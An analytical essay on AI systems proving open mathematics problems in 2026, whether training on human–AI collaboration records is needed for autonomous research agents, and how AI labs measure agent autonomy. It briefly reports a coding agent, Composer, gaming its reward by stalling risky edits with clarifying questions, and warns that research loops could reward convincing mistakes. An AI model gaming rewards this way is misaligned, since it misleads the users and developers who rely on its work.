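Erdős's problem is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's staff were testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems when it found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The model chose the approach, which used sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory. Outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, and one of them,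 Will Sawin, showed that δ can be 0.014. People chose the problem and checked and improved the result, but OpenAI reports no human steering while the model worked on it.

People contributed even less mathematics to the work on the zeta function. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other Claude agents while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The new bound was a by-product that nobody had requested. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped, because Claude had doubted that it could make progress. But a few lines of code could send the same messages, so this kind of help wouldn't require a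 person for long.

OpenAI's staff acted more like managers on the Navier–Stokes problem. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September after staff heard that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents eventually worked on Navier–Stokes at once. The system first made progress on the Euler equations, an easier case. OpenAI then moved resources to Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler result and used its coding agent, Codex, to combine promising ideas from different groups.

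The agents took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) to find the proof. At the price Willison uses, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI says finding all ten summer results cost roughly $2,000.

The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Claude and Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI's agents reached a more famous result in the same line of research in under four days. The comparison is hardly fair, because the agents used a newer model and enormous computing power, and the people managing them had reason to think that a solution was within reach.

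The Riemann hypothesis had the most mathematical guidance of the four. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he says, supplying many of the steps, including one he expected to astonish other mathematicians. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released an AI-generated argument that Alpöge and Claude built on, to 16 November.

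No one has reported a run of the same model without Alpöge. Claude might have found the approach alone with more time, or might have produced another 650 failed ideas.

The October release is the best evidence that AI can prove theorems without a human collaborator. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, thought for about three hours on average. However, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A prompt can contain a hint, so outsiders can't tell how much mathematical help the AI was given on the other problems.

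### How long the phase lasted

The collaboration phase in mathematics lasted six months if it began with OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and ended with the first major unaided proof, in May 2026. If it ended only when unaided proofs became routine, the October release is a reasonable end date, and the phase lasted ten and a half months.

The start date is also uncertain. The November report described collaborations that had already produced results, so useful help began earlier. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 makes the period about three and a half months longer.

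| Start of the phase | Until the first major unaided proof (20 May 2026) | Until routine unaided proofs (6 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's release, 7 August 2025 | 9.4 months | 14 months |
| OpenAI's report, 20 November 2025 | 6 months | 10.5 months |

Unaided proofs had become cheap and frequent by October, but "routine" is a generous description because the model would still probably fail on any particular problem. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63% of the 372 in the release, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. The exact date matters less, because using 21 September, when OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported more than 100 solved problems, would shorten the phase by only two weeks.

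Both end dates also come before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which a mathematician's guidance seems to have mattered. If such guidance still improves the outcome on problems that hard, the collaboration phase had lasted a year by November 2026 and may not be over. AI can work alone on hundreds of problems and still benefit from a person's help with the hardest ones.

Many mathematicians barely experienced a phase of collaboration with AI. Peyré (2026), in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, writes that colleagues had rarely seen AI applied to their own research before the summer of 2026. The most capable models were inside AI companies, so a specialist could go from little contact with AI to reading a finished proof it had produced.

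### What the companies have disclosed about training

The companies have published very little about how they trained these models. OpenAI says the unit-distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Its announcements of the ten summer results and the October release don't describe the training data or the rewards, and neither does Anthropic's account of the zeta result.

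Lean's documented role is checking proofs. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean was important to OpenAI's project and to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. For OpenAI's, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the finished argument into Lean and verifying it. The model also wrote the Lean versions of the ten summer results after finding the arguments.

A proof checker could also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, as it did for DeepMind's AlphaProof. It is plausible that the models of 2026 learned partly this way, but the announcements of these proofs don't confirm it.

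None of the accounts identifies mathematicians' sessions with AI as training data. The nearest thing to evidence comes from the Navier–Stokes dispute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes business products by default. Buckmaster has no evidence that OpenAI trained on the pair's sessions.

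Even if those drafts did enter the training data, that would not show that collaboration records are necessary. Buckmaster worried that a model might have learned the pair's mathematical ideas, which it could equally have learned from a published paper. The data claim is about records of experts correcting an AI. To test it, a company would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes such records, and no company has published such a comparison for mathematics.

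It is unclear whether the models needed records of human-AI collaboration, but they drew heavily on published human mathematics. Claude's result on the zeta function combined several existing papers, including one from 2000. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique, and two recent papers that used or extended it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems.

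### What mathematicians say still needs them

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI wasn't just picking off false conjectures, either. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

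The recent results include proofs by people with heavy AI assistance, so counting them can't show how often AI works alone. They also cover only questions that mathematicians had already asked, and many mathematicians now see asking questions as the important part of their job. Anthropic (2026) similarly argued in February that tests of AI would have to move from solving problems to generating questions about which problems to solve.

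Peyré says that mathematicians notice when one idea could explain two distant problems, then develop a concept that others can use. Peyré thinks AI still has considerable room to improve at asking the right questions and sensing which connections are worth exploring. But AI had already made some striking connections by then. The unit-distance proof applied number theory to elementary geometry, and Sauer wrote that the two problems that shared a technique "could not be farther apart". A list of solved problems can't show whether AI can also turn a connection into a concept that other people adopt.

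Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, rejects the idea that human creativity is special and expects AI to match or surpass the most creative mathematicians soon. If Baker is right, Peyré's division of labour fits the models of 2026 but could be out of date within a few years.

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that almost no true theorem has a direct practical use, so a theorem's importance depends on the value people give it. AI can help explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". This claim is about who has the authority to decide what matters, so it would hold even if AI proposed better questions than any mathematician. It gives people a permanent role in mathematics. But it doesn't show that their involvement leads to better proofs, so it gives no reason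 to expect a longer collaboration phase.

People also have to understand the results. OpenAI described its October manuscripts as a kind of raw research data and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Pagel notes that nobody has read the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that a readable version would be more than 250,000 pages long. The proof probably contains new links between branches of mathematics, but no one knows where.

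Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, since mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could use them in many ways. Aaronson allows an exception for anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. There are signs that AI can already build on results that few people have absorbed. One paper in OpenAI's October release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and four other papers there cite it.

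### Why other fields may be different

A proof checker makes a low success rate tolerable. If OpenAI's model solves 6% of the problems it tries, a computer can pick out the correct proofs once they are in Lean. If a model in a field without a verifier wrote 4,000 equally plausible manuscripts, and a specialist needed a day to judge each one, sorting them would take about 16 working years, and the specialist would make mistakes.

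The checker also lets mathematicians accept an argument that no one understands. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge released only the code, without a paper, and the Lean community could still verify it. A medical researcher who released 17 million lines of unread analysis would persuade nobody, because no program can confirm that the measurements were sound or that the trial included the right patients.

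But Lean can't check whether a theorem answers the question people cared about. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows an external force to act on the fluid. The official rules permit this, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger result with no external force. Lean could check both proofs equally well, but people had to judge which mattered more.

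Lean's proof checking does not explain all of these results. People, not Lean, first checked the unit-distance proof, and only 42% of the results in the October release had complete Lean proofs at first. A general-purpose model that can sustain a long argument in mathematics may be able to do so in other fields. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which would include much of engineering and parts of AI research.

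Mathematics also has a large supply of precise questions, which people developed over centuries. Peyré, who works in applied mathematics, found only one relevant result among OpenAI's more than 700 manuscripts. Part of Peyré's research is on how cells develop, and the difficulty there often comes before there is anything to prove. Mathematicians and biologists have to discuss what an experiment measured and which assumptions are reasonable, then find a mathematical question whose answer would reveal something about the cells. Peyré would find it very hard to hand that stage to AI.

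## Whether synthetic data and reinforcement learning can replace collaboration records

The companies behind the proofs of 2026 have published little about how they trained their systems, but other researchers have described exactly what theirs learned from. Some trained similar systems with and without human records, and comparing these systems can test the data claim. The earliest such comparisons come from games.

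### Human examples as a head start

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. The program learned to pick the player's actual move 57% of the time, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. A year later, after about 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

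The two programs also differed in design, so that score can't isolate the effect of the human games. DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) includes a fairer test, in which a second network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture learned from human games. The human games gave this network an early lead, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours.

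DeepMind needed records of human games to train a strong program for the strategy game StarCraft II. A player chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and the benefit of an early decision may appear only many minutes later, so random play almost never finds a working strategy. DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games between people, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning against other versions of itself then raised that to 99.8%. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) compares versions of the program and reports that one with no human data was very weak. Human games also helped throughout reinforcement learning, because DeepMind penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play.

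*Video PreTraining* (2022) describes a similar result in Minecraft. OpenAI paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a model to infer players' actions from video, then used that model to label 70,000 hours of online footage. OpenAI trained a second model to imitate the players in this footage, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The second model made a diamond pickaxe, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of ten-minute attempts. A randomly initialised model given the same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward.

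A better learning method later removed part of that need. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) presented a program that collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. It learned to predict the consequences of its actions and practised inside those predictions. The task was somewhat easier, since blocks broke faster and the program could stop once it had a diamond. Even so, human play was less necessary than it had seemed in 2022.

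Language models are the most relevant comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer could mark, mostly in mathematics and programming, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand worked examples that models had drafted and people had tidied up. R1's reasoning was much more readable, and it scored 79.8% on the same competition.

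The examples don't account for all of that increase, because R1 also went through several further rounds of training. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published, the model's competition score just after training on the worked examples was lower than R1-Zero's, and it recovered with more reinforcement learning. The examples seem to have improved how the model presented its work more than its mathematical ability.

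In all these cases, human data mostly helped the model start learning. The best models of 2026 already succeed at many research tasks often enough for reinforcement learning to work, so they need that help less than AlphaStar did.

The human data were also mostly records of human work, such as games and videos of people playing without AI. DeepSeek's tidied examples come closest to collaboration records, but they contain the finished text and not the corrections. R1-Zero also relied on human data, because its base model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

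### Software agents that set their own problems

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind AlphaGo Zero to programming. One model plays two roles. In the first, it receives a real software project, works out how to run the tests, and creates a bug by deleting code or undoing an earlier change. It also weakens the tests so they no longer catch the bug. In the second, it has to repair the project, with the missing tests as its only description of what the code should do.

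An automatic check confirms that each bug is real. Tests that used to pass must now fail, and restoring each altered file on its own must make at least one of those tests pass again. When a repair fails, the half-repaired project becomes a new, more complicated problem.

Wei and colleagues wanted bugs that were difficult but not impossible, so they made the reward for a bug depend on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

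reward = 1 − 1.8*s*, or −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The reward is 0.82 for a bug that the model repairs once in ten attempts and −0.62 for one that it repairs nine times in ten. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model could learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number.

Self-play raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on a standard set of 500 real software problems and by 7.8 points on a harder set of 731. The same starting model did worse throughout training when it learned from the same software projects using problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

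This is good evidence that a software agent can do without human-written exercises, but it still needs human-written software. The most successful version undid changes from each project's history, so it learned from the order in which people had built things. Wei and colleagues imagine someone with only a Python interpreter to practise on, who could master the language but would never learn what real programs contain.

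The experiment also leaves collaboration records untested. Both versions learned from records of human work, and neither learned from people correcting an agent.

### Agents that plan, replicate and propose research

For research agents, the reward has to come from papers or experiments instead of a test suite. Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write research plans that met criteria taken from papers. They also tried training the model to imitate a language model's summaries of how each paper solved its problem. Imitation lowered the share of criteria that the model's plans met from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29.7%. The summaries themselves met 24.1%.

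The imitating model copied the summaries' style, down to the first word, but missed requirements stated in the question. This is more evidence against training on poor examples than against imitation in general, since the summaries were vague and written by an AI. A log of an experienced researcher revising a plan could be much better training material.

Training on research plans also carried over between fields. A model trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning research goals, according to AI graders. If general research habits transfer this well, a field with few records of its own may be able to use models trained on another field's records.

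Falck and colleagues built Faraday, which has to run experiments as well as plan them. They trained it on 242 figures from machine-learning papers, then tested it on 68 figures from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the test figures, although it is a small model and relies on GPT-5.5 to write its code. Its average lead was only 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5.

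Falck and colleagues tested whether good instructions could replace the training. Over 24 rounds, Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions using the judge's comments on earlier attempts. The final instructions correctly described the mistakes to avoid, but GPT-5.5 did not improve meaningfully. This suggests that written advice may not be enough to pass on research judgement, and that an agent needs practice. Faraday's practice came from records of human work and used no collaboration records.

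The AI judge gave all these scores. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had chosen those cases because the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead, so the result can't show which system experts would prefer in general.

Si and colleagues, who scored a model's research ideas by running them, relied least on human examples. In one version of the experiment, they gave the model a working program to improve. The model's weights stayed fixed, but it could read its earlier ideas and their scores before proposing the next batch. Within ten rounds, it found a way to train a small model to 69.4% accuracy in mathematics. The original method reached 48.0%, and the best student's method in a Stanford class with the same assignment reached 68.8%.

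The search did much worse on a problem where people had competed for longer. The aim was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. The search used models from late 2025, so newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

In the other version, reinforcement learning led the model to settle on a few easy ideas. In the first batch, 51 of the 128 ideas were variations on two simple changes, and after 68 rounds 119 were. A researcher reading the list would have told the model to try something else, and training on a log of such comments might teach it to do so unprompted. A better reward might also work, although Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising similar ideas and saw no clear gain.

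Rewards are harder to trust when there is no benchmark to improve. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found nine that acted on their own results in a closed loop. Seven of these relied on mechanical re-runs to check their results, and an eighth used a check that only its developers had vouched for. The only system with outside validation inside its loop predated today's language-model agents. Training an agent on rewards from such loops could easily teach it to produce convincing mistakes.

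### What collaboration records have taught so far

Makers of coding tools already train on collaboration records. Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond to its work, turns the responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks that it hasn't become worse. The company first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model, where a user either accepts a suggestion or keeps typing.

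Composer's gains in a test on live users were small. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster.

Jackson and colleagues give a good reason to use real people. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model that plays the user introduces its own errors, while a real user's reaction is correct by definition if the goal is to please that user.

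However, an autonomous research agent works without a user, and Composer learned to write edits that users keep, which depends partly on knowing how to work with someone as well as on writing good code. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward included no penalty for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward to stop this. A research agent working alone overnight has nobody to ask, so more training of this kind could even make it worse.

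This may change as people hand over longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages, so users will judge complete results instead of single edits. These judgements would be much closer to what a research agent needs to learn, but there would be far fewer of them.

GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, is collecting similar records. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that from 24 April 2026 the company trains on prompts, outputs, code and feedback from individual users who don't opt out. The policy excludes business and enterprise customers. In an internal trial with data from Microsoft employees, users accepted more of the model's suggestions, which again measures how well the model assists someone.

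OpenAI has sought records of professional work outside programming. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, drawing on a WIRED report, reports that OpenAI and the training-data company Handshake AI asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets, code and other files from real jobs. According to eWeek, the files set a human standard for judging models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says they would also help train models.

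Either way, these are records of human work. A contractor hands over the finished file and the request that prompted it, which can teach a model what a good answer looks like, but mostly not the failed drafts that supporters of a collaboration phase care about. If OpenAI trains on the files, it presumably doubts that synthetic data is enough for office work, but if it uses them only for testing, we can't infer anything about training from the purchase.

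Researchers outside these companies also have some collaboration records to study. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Users push back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns, and the agents ask for clarification in only about 3%. The logs therefore contain many human corrections, most of which the agent didn't ask for.

A correction can be useful without changing a model's weights. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into skills the agent can reuse. If this works well for research, a laboratory could benefit from a few dozen sessions, too few to train a model. But Falck and colleagues tried to improve GPT-5.5 with better instructions and failed, which is a reason for doubt.

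Published results show that collaboration records can make a coding assistant more useful to the person in charge. They measure kept edits and accepted suggestions, so they don't show whether the same records would help a model run a whole project by itself.

### The price of a trial

Reinforcement learning replaces advice with trials, so its appeal depends on how much compute each trial takes. Suppose a model needs 10,000 trials to learn a skill. If each trial takes half an hour on one GPU, the total is 5,000 GPU-hours. The total rises to 1.68 billion GPU-hours if each trial takes a week on 1,000 GPUs, which would occupy 100,000 GPUs for almost two years.

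The figure of 10,000 trials is realistic. Si and colleagues ran 10,240 trials (40 batches of 256) on their mathematics problem to raise the average accuracy of the model's ideas from 25% to 34%.

Most published experiments fall between those two extremes. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the results of 2,653 machine-learning experiments, which took 171,862 GPU-hours in total, or about 65 each. The experiments that used reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming took the most, about 407 GPU-hours each. The last column below assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

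| Trial | GPU-hours per trial | GPU-hours for 10,000 trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on one GPU | 0.5 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training a very small language model (Si and colleagues) | 3.3 | 33,000 | $67,000 |
| Average experiment (Wang and colleagues) | 65 | 650,000 | $1.3 million |
| Reinforcement learning for programming (Wang and colleagues) | 407 | 4.1 million | $8.1 million |
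| A week on 1,000 GPUs | 168,000 | 1.68 billion | $3.4 billion |

Human judgement about which experiment to run is worth more as trials become more expensive. If a researcher's advice makes one trial in ten unnecessary, it saves $1,000 in the top row, which is too little to justify paying an expert to screen the half-hour trials. In the bottom row it saves about $340 million, enough for a laboratory to pay a large team of experts to choose among the week-long trials.

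When trials are expensive, a model also has fewer results to learn from. No laboratory is likely to have results from 10,000 week-long runs on 1,000 GPUs, so an agent can't learn by trial and error which runs will work. Researchers who have watched a few dozen such runs may have a useful sense of which will. A model could learn some of that from a log of their decisions and reasons, which is probably the best argument for using collaboration records as training data.

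The case holds only while people choose experiments better than AI does. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can choose. They had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the modified programs, and asked five leading models to predict each result from the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49).

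Under a simple statistical model, a forecaster's top-ranked idea yields on average √R² of the gain from the best idea available. Claude's R² is 0.49, so its top choice would yield 70% of that gain. A laboratory that can run only one experiment would therefore do much better with Claude's choice than with a random one, but it would still miss an average of 30% of the possible gain.

Models rank ideas better when they can read about earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a list of past changes and their measured results, then asked it to rank new ones. The correlation between its ranking and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the past experiments came from the same setup, and from 0.63 to 0.73 when they came only from other setups. In one setup, the researchers tested 13 models, and the weakest model with the records ranked ideas better than the strongest model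 without them.

Each of these records contains a setup, a change and a result, but no conversation between a person and an AI. *MLE-World* (2026) uses the runs of five AI agents to train a model to predict what a machine-learning program will output. It includes failed runs because a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs.

Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the models with experienced researchers, so it is unclear which would choose better. People may well have an advantage on the most expensive experiments, which have the fewest past results to read.

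### Small trials in place of large ones

Researchers usually try a small version of an expensive experiment first, and an AI agent can do the same. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much this helps. Their agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. At every step it wrote 15 candidate programs but could run only one in full.

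The agent scored 0.684 on average when it chose at random, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The score was 0.711 when a language model chose after reading the candidates and the earlier results, and 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments first, even though the pilots used up some of the 24 hours.

Foster and colleagues also calculated that the agent would have scored 0.748 if it could have run all 15 candidates without using extra resources and kept the one that did best in its own tests. Reading alone therefore captured about 42% of the possible improvement (0.027 of 0.064), and pilots raised this to about 70%. A person could have added only the remaining 30%, at least in this part of the work.

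Pilots can save even more compute when the full experiment is very large. If a laboratory tests 10,000 ideas in half-hour trials and runs only the best ten for a week each on 1,000 GPUs, it needs about 1.7 million GPU-hours, roughly a thousandth of what it would need to run all 10,000 at full size.

The saving depends on whether ideas that work in one setting also work in another, and they don't always. One of Wang and colleagues' setups already used Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the score by 0.018. The variant made the score worse by 0.036. Claude, which saw no past results, predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035, perhaps because the description of the setup showed that it already used Muon.

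The models in that example were similar in size. The difference between a half-hour trial and a run on 1,000 GPUs is much larger, and Si and colleagues warn that their best small-scale ideas may not work at larger scales. AI is likely to learn which small results to believe among the last parts of this judgement if it learns from trials, since every lesson requires a large run. But a laboratory's archive of past large runs would contain many of the same lessons, and an AI could read it without working alongside anyone.

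### The experiment that would decide the matter

To test the data claim directly, a laboratory would train the same base model with and without collaboration records and give each version long research projects to do alone. A fair test needs at least three versions:

- **Human logs:** the model trains on records of researchers working with AI agents, including their corrections and rejected attempts.
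- **No logs:** the model trains on the same amount of other material, such as papers, code and the runs of unattended agents.
- **AI comments:** the model trains on the logs with every human comment replaced by one from an AI reviewer.

Logs contain realistic projects, code and experimental results as well as human judgement. If the version with human logs did best, the version with AI comments would help developers tell whether the researchers' comments were responsible or whether any record of a real project would have worked.

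All the versions would then get the same reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The base model should have seen as few conversations between people and AI as possible, because otherwise even the version without logs would have learned from some. This is hard to arrange with a recent model, since such conversations are now common on the web.

The test projects should last for days and include decisions that no program can grade, such as when to abandon an idea. Experts would grade the results without knowing which version had produced them. A laboratory would need about 385 projects per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. At $3,000 of model use per project, the budget that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, testing three versions would cost about $3.5 million. Grading more than a thousand papers would probably be harder than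 paying for the model use.

A laboratory could start with a cheaper version in software. *SWE-chat* provides real corrections, and Wei and colleagues have shown how to compare two training methods on the same projects. But the most important records for research are the logs of experienced researchers, and AI companies have the best access to those because their staff use agents in their work every day.

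The most informative result would be how the gap between the two versions changes during training. If the version without logs starts behind and catches up, the logs gave a head start, as human games did in Go. If the gap stays the same or widens as reinforcement learning continues, the logs contain something the model isn't learning from trials.

If the version without logs became a good autonomous researcher, that would refute the claim that collaboration records are necessary. Failure would make the claim more plausible but would not prove it, because a better training method might succeed later, as one did in Minecraft.

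## What human steering still adds in AI research

The companies best placed to test whether human steering improves AI research already publish figures on how their own researchers work with AI agents. According to these figures, people still steer most of the work, but agents finish a fast-growing share of it unaided, so AI research looks like a field in its collaboration phase. However, no company has measured whether people and AI together do better than the AI would alone.

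### OpenAI's intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

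OpenAI says that its automated researcher will work under human supervision. The system would count as an autonomous research agent if its supervisors only read the results, but it would be a more capable assistant if they corrected its course every few hours.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. OpenAI measured running time, although Kahn describes the August figure as more than three days of research output for every human day. An agent that ran for eight hours without producing anything useful would still add a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that the extra hours produce a matching amount of science.

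In November OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the new average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. For more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four simultaneous agents. "Researcher" here includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

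### How OpenAI counts a success

In the six months before OpenAI's September report, at least one human intervention occurred in more than half of the tasks its researchers successfully completed with coding agents that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the past sessions, and excluded those with uncertain outcomes, along with any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

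The November report concentrates on tasks that agents completed with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the November estimates aren't exactly comparable with the September ones. It also warned that researchers may have changed what work they give to agents, in which case better agents would explain only part of the increase.

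A change in the mix of tasks could by itself produce an increase of this size. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents didn't improve.

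Changes in delegation can also hide progress. Once agents can handle the easy tasks, researchers may give them tasks that used to seem hopeless, and the success rate may fall even as the agents get better. OpenAI reports that its researchers delegated more long and high-level tasks during 2026, so the agents may have improved more than the table shows. Grouping the tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

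Researchers also have less time to watch each agent. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who only supervised could spend about two and a half hours on each eight-hour stretch of agent work. At 5.7, that falls to under an hour and a half. Less supervision could by itself raise the unaided success rate. Under OpenAI's method, a task doesn't count as an unaided success if a researcher made a suggestion, even if the agent would have finished without it. A researcher who looked in and made a suggestion in March may be too busy to do so by October, so an identical task would then count.

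Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better at research than they are. A program either runs or crashes, so the classifier can usually detect whether the agent fixed it. It is much harder to tell from a log whether an analysis answered the right question, and a researcher's judgement is most likely to matter in those cases.

### Which work agents do alone

The difference between 79% and 25% is larger than the improvement over seven months in either row of the table. Autonomy in AI research therefore varies by task. An agent that watches a training run has a narrow job with frequent feedback, because it can compare the measurements with what they should be. Code that serves a model has to be correct, fast, and compatible with a lot of other software.

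*ZGCM-1* reports a similar comparison from a much smaller project, the development of an open model with about seven billion parameters. Nine core contributors rated how independently their agents worked in each part of the development. They rated the agents as more independent in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement and direction.

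The two sources agree about monitoring but seem to disagree about deployment, since serving code was a weak point for OpenAI's agents. The tasks may be different, because deploying a small model with existing tools is probably easier than writing new code to serve a very large one. The ZGCM-1 ratings also come from nine people rating a workflow they had built themselves.

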